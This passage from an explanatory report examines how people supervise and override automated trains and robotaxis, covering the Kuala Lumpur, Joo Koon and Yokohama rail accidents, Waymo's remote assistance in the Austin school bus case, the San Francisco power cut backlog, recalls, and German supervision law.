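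Some protection can remain after a person takes over from the automation. Bernama reports that the operator enlarged the protected area around trains that lose communication, so that approaching trains stop further away. The committee recommended better electronic tracking of such trains as a long-term measure. A former chief executive of Prasarana, which owns the line, had rejected satellite tracking as an unnecessary expense for an accident that happens "once in a blue moon", according to The Vibes' *Human error behind Kelana Jaya LRT collision, ex-Prasarana CEO posits* (2021). Satellite signals also do not reach into tunnels. Axle counters, track sensors that count the wheels entering and leaving each section, can detect a train even when all its electronics have failed. They are expensive and rarely needed, but without them the remaining protection depends on staff who rarely practise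 handling such failures.

Handing the train back to the automation needs as much care as taking over. Wee said that the control centre must make sure the driver has finished and is moving in the right direction before it lifts the reservation. The software could enforce this by keeping the reservation in place until Train 40 has reached the re-entry point, its onboard units are communicating again and the system has confirmed that the train is in automatic mode. A controller who wrongly thought the train had left would then be unable to release the one behind. The control centre would still need a way to lift the reservation if the units never recovered, and a second person with separate evidence would be most useful in that case.

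By May 2022 the operator had completed all 16 short- and medium-term recommendations, according to The Star's *All short and medium-term LRT improvements already implemented, says Transport Ministry* (2022). These included the second driver, checklists, powerful torches and audits of the track markers. The seven long-term measures, which included the better tracking, regular retraining and simulations, were not yet complete. The first changes thus mostly helped people follow the procedure, while the better tracking, which would depend least on them, took longer.

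Staff also need to know when a protection has gone, so that they can take over from the automation if necessary. In 2017 two trains collided at Joo Koon station in Singapore after a series of failures removed the protective "bubble" around one of them. *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* says the failures had to occur in a specific order, which the supplier, Thales, had not anticipated. These trains had staff on board, but neither they nor the control centre knew that the bubble could disappear. Khaw said that if they had known, the captain of the second train could have switched to a restricted manual mode or used the emergency stop.

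### The Yokohama reversal

In Kuala Lumpur, people made their mistakes after the automation had stopped Train 40 safely, but on the Seaside Line in Yokohama the automation itself drove a train the wrong way. At 8:15 pm on 1 June 2019, a train that should have left the Shin-Sugita terminus reversed into the buffers at 25 km/h, when they could absorb an impact at only up to 10 km/h. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

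The Japan Transport Safety Board traced the reversal to a broken cable. Separate cables carried the outbound and inbound signals to the motor controllers. Vibration had gradually worn the outbound cable's insulation against a steel edge, and the cable broke on an outbound trip that left the terminus at about 7:15 pm. The train kept going because the motor controllers stored the last direction they had received. The next trip was inbound and used the other cable, so it went normally. When the train was due to go outbound again, neither cable carried a signal. The motor controllers used the stored direction, which was now inbound, and drove the train towards the buffers.

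The ground equipment had checked the direction before departure, but it used the wrong evidence, a confirmation from separate cables that select which end of the train is the front. Those cables were working, so the train appeared ready to leave in the right direction and no alarm sounded. The train could also detect backward movement, but only if a direction signal was present.

The train hit the buffers about eight seconds after it started to move. The controllers could have stopped it remotely, but their screens showed no sign of trouble until the emergency brake came on, at about the moment of impact. Even an immediate alarm would have left them very little time to understand it and respond.

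The Board pointed out that a crew could be expected to notice a train going backwards and stop it, whereas an unattended train has to detect this itself. The designers had used a detection function based on ordinary trains, where it was meant to detect a train rolling back on a slope. Responsibility for the whole design was also unclear. The line's operator said it had asked the vehicle manufacturer to lead the design work, while the manufacturer said it could not understand all the functions of the specialised automatic driving equipment.

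After the accident, the operator changed the system to take the confirmation from the two cables that control the motors. The motors now run only when exactly one of the cables carries a signal. If the train moves when neither cable carries a signal, the emergency brake comes on.

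## Waymo's remote assistance and the Austin school bus

Remote staff at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, normally deal with a car only when it sends them a request. They do not follow the cars, whereas the controllers of a driverless metro watch the whole line and can stop any train on it. Waymo can therefore support thousands of cars with a few dozen people, as long as the cars detect when they need help and the people answer correctly. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a request for a person to check whether the bus's signals were active. The person answered incorrectly, and the car drove past the bus.

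### How a help request works

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people remotely assist their self-driving vehicles. Waymo's letter to Markey (2026), signed by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, explains the company's process.

Suppose a parked lorry blocks most of a street. The car sends a help request, which it may do even when it could confidently continue alone. Software assigns the request to an available remote assistance agent, a person certified for that type of request. For simple requests, the agent checks whether the car is empty or clean. Helping the car find a path around the lorry is harder and requires a different tool.

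While the agent studies the scene, the car stays in control and keeps working on the problem. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests before the agent answers. The average time from request to advice, including the agent's thinking time, is "a matter of seconds".

The car can follow an agent's advice, delay acting on it or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited before taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the agent proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so. After helping a car, the agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from another. Waymo logs all exchanges and audits them regularly.

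Agents do not help the car avoid collisions, since they could not respond quickly enough. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, describes a crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old hurried into the road between two queued vehicles, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then phoned the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

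### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a public summary of the letter. The fleet had about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 per agent. That ratio works only while few cars need help at once, and many needed it during a power cut in San Francisco.

About half of the agents work in the United States, in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. The median one-way delay between a car and an agent is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for the Philippine ones. An Event Response Team, based only in the United States, handles the most complex work. Its members respond to collisions, talk to the police and passengers, and arrange towing.

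All agents retrain every six months. Waymo measures the accuracy and speed of their answers. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses the relevant certificate and has to retrain before returning to live work.

Waymo's agents handle a series of short tasks, so they avoid the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge warned about. But they have even less time to prepare, because they join a scene that is already under way and have seconds to understand it. If a bus stopped half a minute before an agent joined, the agent did not see it stop.

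### How the other companies do it

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares the seven companies using their letters and later correspondence. The table combines the report's figures with details from the letters.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information or advice | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania |
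| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve one that the car proposes | 100–140 ms; 500 at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms from the car, 80 to it | Nevada |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car a short distance, and drive it slowly as a last resort | Not given | Texas, California |
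| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 ms from the US, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst | United States |

Tesla is the only one of the seven that allows its staff to drive a car remotely in ordinary service. In its letter, Tesla describes this as a last resort, for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

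Those limits matter because safety now depends on the operator and the connection. At 10 mph a car covers about 4.5 metres a second. If the connection took 300 milliseconds each way, the car would travel 2.7 metres between a camera picking up an obstacle and the operator's command reaching the brakes, even if the operator reacted instantly. Waymo has a more restricted tool for a car that has stopped next to the shoulder of a fast road. A member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the traffic lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

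For the other companies, a slow answer should cause only a delay. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that if a specialist fails to respond for any reason, the lorry should remain safe, perhaps by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars also look for a safe place to stop if they cannot keep a stable connection. Markey's office regards such designs as a sign that the vehicles rely on timely human information. They do need it to continue the journey, but a vehicle that can stop safely without an answer meets SAE's condition for level 4.

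Markey's office also criticises the variation in delays. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard gives a limit for remote advice. The extra tenth of a second for agents in the Philippines is small compared with the seconds an agent takes to answer. A much longer delay could matter, for instance if the agent saw an image of a bus from before its lights came on.

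Waymo's agents in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places its cars serve. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing an American driving test. The difference could matter for school buses, because drivers in many countries never have to stop for one, although the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was working in Michigan.

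### How often people step in

All seven companies refused to say how often people help their vehicles. Waymo calls the figures trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress and growth plans. It also considers the number of requests a poor measure of the car's ability, since the car resolves most of them before an agent replies. May Mobility adds that companies measure how often people help in different ways, so comparing their figures could mislead.

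Markey's office answers that the companies make bold claims about autonomy and safety, and that the public cannot judge those claims without knowing how much human help the vehicles receive. Waymo is right that a raw count would say little about autonomy. A cautious car might ask more questions than a worse one that fails to notice its own uncertainty. But regulators would need to know how many requests people answer in order to estimate the risk from wrong answers:

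wrong answers acted on = requests answered × share answered wrongly × share of wrong answers the car accepts

For example, if agents answered 40,000 requests a week and got one in a thousand wrong, and the cars accepted half of the wrong answers, the cars would act on 20 wrong answers a week. With 4,000 requests at the same rates, they would act on two. These figures are invented because Waymo hasn't published the number of requests answered, the error rate, or how often cars accept wrong answers.

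Waymo publishes a lot about crashes. In its letter, it reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. It also does not redact the descriptions in its crash reports to the federal regulator. But a remote assistant's wrong answer may never appear in such reports if it causes no crash. Investigators could reconstruct the Austin case in detail partly because the school bus carried cameras.

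Motional has disclosed useful information about its remote interactions without giving a rate. About 90% of them concerned unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, compared with about 6% by 2026. This suggests that its software got better at passing such obstacles, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request became more common.

### East Oltorf Street, 12 January 2026

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the Austin incident. At about 7:55 am, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side. The road had two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no barrier between them, so Texas law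 required drivers in both directions to stop.

An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. The agent in Novi replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

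The Waymo car was empty, so waiting would not have delayed a passenger. If the agent had never replied, the car would presumably have stayed stopped until the bus retracted its stop arms. The design apparently coped with a missing answer, but the agent's wrong answer removed the protection the car had provided by stopping.

### What may have gone wrong with the question

The NTSB has not said what the agent saw or why the agent answered "No". The question had weaknesses, whether or not they caused the error. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could mean that the agent saw some other vehicle or a school bus with its signals off. If the agent had no other answer to choose, "No" could also have meant that the agent could not see any signals.

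The agent could have missed the signals for several reasons. The lights were flashing, so a still image or a brief glance might have caught them between flashes. The three passing cars drove between the bus and the Waymo car and could have blocked the view of the stop arms. The agent may also have taken the passing traffic as evidence that the bus was not loading. The picture might have been outdated, although the usual delay to an American centre is too short to explain that. Pressure to answer quickly might also have contributed, since Waymo measures handling time as well as correctness.

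A safer form would ask two separate questions and offer "I can't tell" as an answer to each. It could show the agent a short video from before the car stopped, which would make flashing lights and moving stop arms easier to see. The car would proceed only if the agent made a positive finding, for example that the stop arms are folded and the lights are off. An agent who couldn't see the stop arms would have to answer "I can't tell", and the car would wait.

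### Why the car did not reject the answer

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances.

The assurances are most convincing for suggested paths. If an agent proposes a path with a cyclist in it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. In Austin, the car was uncertain about what the scene meant, and the agent answered incorrectly. No obstacle blocked the road, so a check for collisions would not have exposed the mistake. To reject the answer, the car needed to give more weight to its own evidence about the signals than to the agent's reply.

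A car can give an agent's answer some weight without treating it as final. Suppose the car estimates a 70% probability that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. A "No" reduces the odds that the signals are active from 7:3 to 1:21, a probability of about 4.5%. If wrongly passing a bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, then under the threshold formula for alerts, the car should wait whenever the probability is above about 1%. It should therefore keep waiting despite the agent's answer.

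If a second agent also answered "No", the probability would fall to about 0.1%, low enough to proceed, but only if the two agents did not share a blocked view. Waiting a few seconds and looking again would often provide better evidence.

The car's collision avoidance still gave the students some protection as it passed. But that protection is limited when a child emerges from between vehicles, as the Santa Monica crash showed 11 days later. The law makes drivers stop for school buses so that a child's safety does not depend on a driver's reactions.

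### Findings and guesses

In March 2026 a trade magazine reported the preliminary account under the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (School Bus Fleet, 2026). The NTSB had established that the agent gave a wrong answer and that the car then moved. It had not determined the probable cause, which might include the wording of the question, the picture on the agent's screen, the agent's training, or the car's rule for using the answer.

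In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, also warns against guessing the cause. He expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026, and the NTSB appears not to have published one by early December. It has extended its inquiries, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that they include an incident on 25 March in which a Waymo car passed a school bus. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot impose them.

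### The school bus recall

The wrong answer came after Waymo had recalled its software for a different fault involving school buses, described in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing.

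Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September 2025. Its engineers identified the fault in October, and by 17 November the company had installed the fix in all 3,067 affected cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault. It decided on a formal recall in December.

During this time, Austin's school district, which had documented 19 violations, asked Waymo to narrow the cars' operating domain by not driving when students were going to and from school. On 24 November the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, asked Waymo whether it would comply (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined and said it believed the recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin reported five more incidents after the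 fixes.

Waymo and its critics disagree about how serious the problem is. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Koopman roughly estimates that the cars commit perhaps ten times as many school bus violations as human drivers. Both could be true if Waymo's cars illegally pass more buses but are less likely to hit a child when they do. Testing either claim would require counting how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus. Five human drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, so people break the rule too, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how often.

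In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026), Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The inquiry will examine what caused the later incidents. Some may have the same cause as the earlier ones, but the 12 January incident also involved a wrong answer, which the original software fix was not meant to address.

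### Off the freeways

California used a more forceful kind of override. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 after several cars entered sections closed for construction, and began to restore it in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). In between, it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis over the problem (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

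The problem came back, and on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, despite the earlier restrictions and corrections. Another had tried to pass police vehicles on Interstate 280 while officers were slowing the traffic behind them. Waymo said that no one was hurt and no car hit anything.

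Remote assistance offers little protection against such errors. If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing prompts it to send a request, so the error is a miss, and no agent is watching the car to catch it. If a car does send a request at 65 mph, it travels about 145 metres while waiting five seconds for an answer, unless it slows down. Stopping in a freeway lane to wait is also dangerous.

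Waymo extended the pause to its other freeway markets. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its service on ordinary streets continued.

On 20 November Waymo announced two more recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for mishandling junctions where a person directs the traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, and that the cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. An officer's raised hand is itself an override, and a remote agent may not have time to pass it on. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that such signals are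 hard for software because the car may lose sight of the officer, or the person waving it through a red light may not be an officer.

A software recall can leave the cars in service while the company works on a fix, and the school bus inquiry shows that the first fix may not be enough. A restriction removes the danger at once, even if nobody yet knows the cause, but it also stops trips that would have gone well. Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to accept a restriction, while the DMV could impose one because Waymo needs its permits.

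Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that in late November Waymo still had no final fix for the fault that had led its cars to enter closed lanes 11 times. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that Waymo had already installed the update for manual traffic control. The freeway restriction appears to have remained in force in early December. Before the DMV lifts it, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo plans to continue its freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

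## The San Francisco power cut, when many cars asked for help at once

On 20 December 2025, three weeks before the school bus incident in Austin, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Hundreds of Waymo cars encountered unlit traffic lights within a few hours, and the company's remote assistance agents could not keep up with the requests for help. Cars waited at junctions for answers, and some stopped cars blocked buses, firefighters and an ambulance.

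### From dark signals to a suspended service

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Before crossing, a car sometimes asks an agent to confirm that it should go. This confirmation is an approval because the car waits until an agent deals with the request, as Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

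The city gave its account two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the fire, police and emergency departments. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic lights are out, but Waymo's cars cope |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
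| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:28 pm | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about a car blocking a street near a fire; ten minutes later, one is still on hold |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
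| 6 to 8 pm | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that some cars stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 robotaxis, but that is the number of stops. Waymo also says some stops had causes other than the power cut, such as ordinary traffic.

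Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks collected cars 62 times and that first responders moved two others, but the city's records show that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents. SFMTA thinks the true number is probably much higher, because staff in an emergency put their main duties before paperwork.

The public figures do not show how long each stop lasted. At a conference with the regulator in January, Waymo refused to give even the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it still declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

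Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. Some cars may therefore have lost contact with the agents altogether. Waymo attributes the slow answers to the number of requests.

### How many machines one person can serve

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can run the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula:

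machines per person = (time a machine runs unattended / time per intervention) + 1

The 1 stands for the machine the person is currently helping. For example, if a car runs for 21 minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds, one agent can serve 43 cars. The two times are invented, but the result is about Waymo's ratio of cars to agents.

The formula assumes that the machines are alike and independent, and that no two need help at once. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the time per intervention, which cut the predicted capacity by up to 67% in their simulation of people each supervising four military drones. Most of the waiting occurred because people had not noticed that a drone needed attention. Waymo's software avoids much of this delay by assigning each request to an available agent, but it can't prevent a queue when no agent is free.

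When cars ask for help independently of one another, total demand stays steady. Suppose 1,000 cars each send two requests an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds. On average, 17 agents are busy. In any given minute some cars ask more than usual and others less, but these differences largely cancel out, so the number of busy agents seldom exceeds 30. A company with 70 agents appears to have more than twice the staff it needs. But a power cut makes all the cars in the area ask more often at the same time, so their extra requests add up.

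Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out how to staff a remote support centre when requests arrive in batches. In their main example, a single car sends many simulated versions of the road ahead to many people at once. A burst of requests from many cars would load the centre similarly. Daw and colleagues base the number of staff on the probability that demand exceeds capacity, so a centre with plenty of staff for an average hour can still have too few by their standard.

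### How the queue grows

Agents can fall behind quickly. In a hypothetical case, 70 agents who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 8,400 requests an hour. If a power cut makes 1,000 cars each ask for help ten times an hour, 10,000 requests arrive each hour. After one hour, 1,600 requests are unanswered and a new one waits about 11 minutes. After two hours, the wait is about 23 minutes.

This calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a car stuck at one junction does not reach the next, so it sends fewer requests. If each car can have only one request open and drives for six minutes between requests, the wait settles at about 40 seconds. But agents may need longer to judge a crowded junction. If each answer takes a minute, more than half of the cars are standing still at any time, and the wait settles at just over seven minutes only because those cars send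 no new requests.

Waits can also grow sharply before the agents are fully busy, because requests arrive irregularly and idle time before a rush does not help an agent handle it. Agents can clear a backlog only when requests slow down, and the busier they are, the less spare time they have to catch up. Even a small rush then delays the requests that come after it. If one agent takes an average of 30 seconds per request and requests arrive at random, the average wait is 30 seconds when the agent is busy half of the time, four and a half minutes at 90% and nearly ten minutes at 95%.

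A pool of 70 agents delays this rise, because any free agent can take the next request. On the same assumptions, the average wait is only about a second when the agents are busy 90% of the time. At 99% it is about 40 seconds, and above full load it grows for as long as the overload lasts. Waits at a large centre can therefore stay short until shortly before it fails. In San Francisco, Waymo saw no notable problems at dark signals for the first few hours, then suspended its service within an hour of the surge.

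Keeping some slack shortens the average wait and may also help agents perform better. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. By that standard, the 70 agents in the example should plan to answer at most about 5,900 requests an hour. Above that rate, they may make more mistakes as well as answer later.

### Safe alone, a hazard in numbers

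A car that stops because of uncertainty has a low risk of hitting anyone, which is the risk that SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition addresses, but it can still block an ambulance. At 5:14 pm on 20 December, dispatchers sent an ambulance to the area around Natoma and 7th Streets, and a disabled Waymo car delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue, although the first crew had already arrived. Stopped Waymo cars also delayed public transport in seven reported incidents, once for 41 minutes.

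SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledged that its records come from emergency work and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It reported no deaths or injuries from the delays.

Other drivers can usually go around one stopped car. As stopped cars multiply, emergency crews are more likely to meet one and less likely to find a clear detour. As a made-up example, if stopped cars block one junction in 500, a fire engine that crosses ten junctions has a 2% chance of meeting a blocked one. If they block one in 20, the chance is 40%. The power cut also gave the crews more to do, as the fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day, some of them from people stuck in lifts.

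The cars can also block each other. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were doing this in pictures from that day. Somebody may have to move particular cars first to free the others, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case.

A human driver stopped at a dark signal can pull aside on hearing a siren, but moving a driverless car may take several steps. Firefighters first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Every step except the hand signals requires someone at the company to answer.

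On 20 December, dispatchers called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At the March hearing, Waymo said that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. As a result, the city lost much of its ability to override the cars when it most needed it. The hotline had already proved unreliable on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with that incident only after the mayor sent a text.

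A late answer to any one car only delayed that car. But because hundreds of cars were in the same district, other people's safety came to depend on how fast the agents and the hotline answered.

### Ways to prevent a backlog

Many of the requests were about the same power cut, so one answer to all of them could remove much of the queue. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the reason for the dark signals and reduces their requests. If this removed 80% of the requests in the example, 2,000 an hour would remain, well within the agents' capacity.

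But a shared answer can settle only what the junctions have in common, such as the power being out. Each car still has to judge whether a pedestrian is crossing or a police officer is directing traffic. Police managed some junctions by hand that day, and Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 because its cars mishandled such junctions. A wrong shared answer would also affect the whole area, whereas the agent's mistake in Austin misdirected one car. It would be sensible to have a second person check the boundary of the marked region, and to let the marking expire unless someone renews it.

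Waymo is also reducing the number of confirmations. It says it introduced them out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to a larger fleet, so that cars cross junctions with failed traffic lights "more decisively". This removes a check when streets are unusually disorderly. The value of that check depends on how often agents told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone, which Waymo has not published. If agents almost always approved, the confirmations added delay and little safety. The figure of 7,000 crossings can't show whether the confirmations were useful unless we also know how many crossings had an agent's approval.

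Ranking requests by danger can move a car that is blocking an ambulance to the front of the queue, although it does not shorten the queue. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a system for prioritising operational problems. Such a system needs data on which stopped cars are in the way, and a car may not be able to detect this itself. The city already sends robotaxi companies messages to avoid an emergency scene, and its fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect these directly to its software. Waymo's representative, Sam Cooper, could not commit to that at the hearing. The hotline also needs its own staff, so that a surge in ordinary requests cannot tie them up. Since July 2026, a state law has required companies to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds, although the car may still be slow to move.

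Reserve staff would help if they could start almost at once. In the example, keeping up with 10,000 requests an hour would take at least 84 agents, about five times the 17 who are busy in a normal hour. Waymo says it can add agents as demand requires, but at the hearing it could not say how many staff it had added for surges. Agents who normally help cars in other cities could cover a local power cut, although remote agents cannot tow cars. They would be less help in a disaster that also disrupted communications.

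### Taking cars off the road

Withdrawing cars early depends less on answers from agents than the other remedies do. Waymo now has an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. On 20 December, it could have acted sooner on the signals that were out at noon. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said the electricity company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic, and that it did not cancel trips at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely.

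Withdrawing cars late can make the disruption worse, because cars returning to the depot also have to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. Even so, reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended the service. Parking nearby is better when there is room at the kerb, because it takes a car out of traffic without a long drive.

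Heavy traffic after a fireworks display caused the next mass stoppage, on 4 July 2026. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck, and some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Sending fewer cars to the area might have helped, but marking a blackout would not have. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for tougher rules. In a letter quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), he cited reports that "public safety manual overrides did not work as designed".

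Federal officials took up the problem the same month. In a letter to developers, NHTSA described a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders, including by blocking ambulances and firefighters. Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to prevent such interference (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping robotaxis off the streets was acceptable as a short-term answer for some events but not as a permanent one, because people such as hospital staff still have to get to work.

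Waymo has since begun to take cars off the road before storms. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* describes how Waymo reduced its fleet ahead of a storm on 18 November 2026 and paused the service at about 11 am. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service from Monday 23 November, before the next storm. An earthquake would come without warning, so cars already on the road would have to find somewhere to park without waiting for an agent.

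## Supervising driverless vehicles under German law

German law requires a driverless vehicle to have a human supervisor, but the vehicle must stop safely on its own if it loses its radio link. Germany's Road Traffic Act lists the supervisor's duties, whereas Waymo's agents follow company procedures. A supervisor who neglects the duties in the Act may owe damages to someone the vehicle injures.

Parliament added these rules to the Act in 2021 as sections 1d to 1l, and a 2022 ordinance supplies the details. The federal justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz) publishes the current texts of the Act, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), and the ordinance, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). Parliament last amended both in May 2026. In *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice*, the federal government (Bundesregierung) listed short shuttle routes,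 driverless links between logistics centres and rural transport at quiet times among the uses it expected.

### Matching duties

The Act defines the technical supervisor as the natural person, not a company, who can deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres while it is operating. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must make sure someone carries out the supervisor's tasks, and can delegate them to another person (Library of Congress, 2021).

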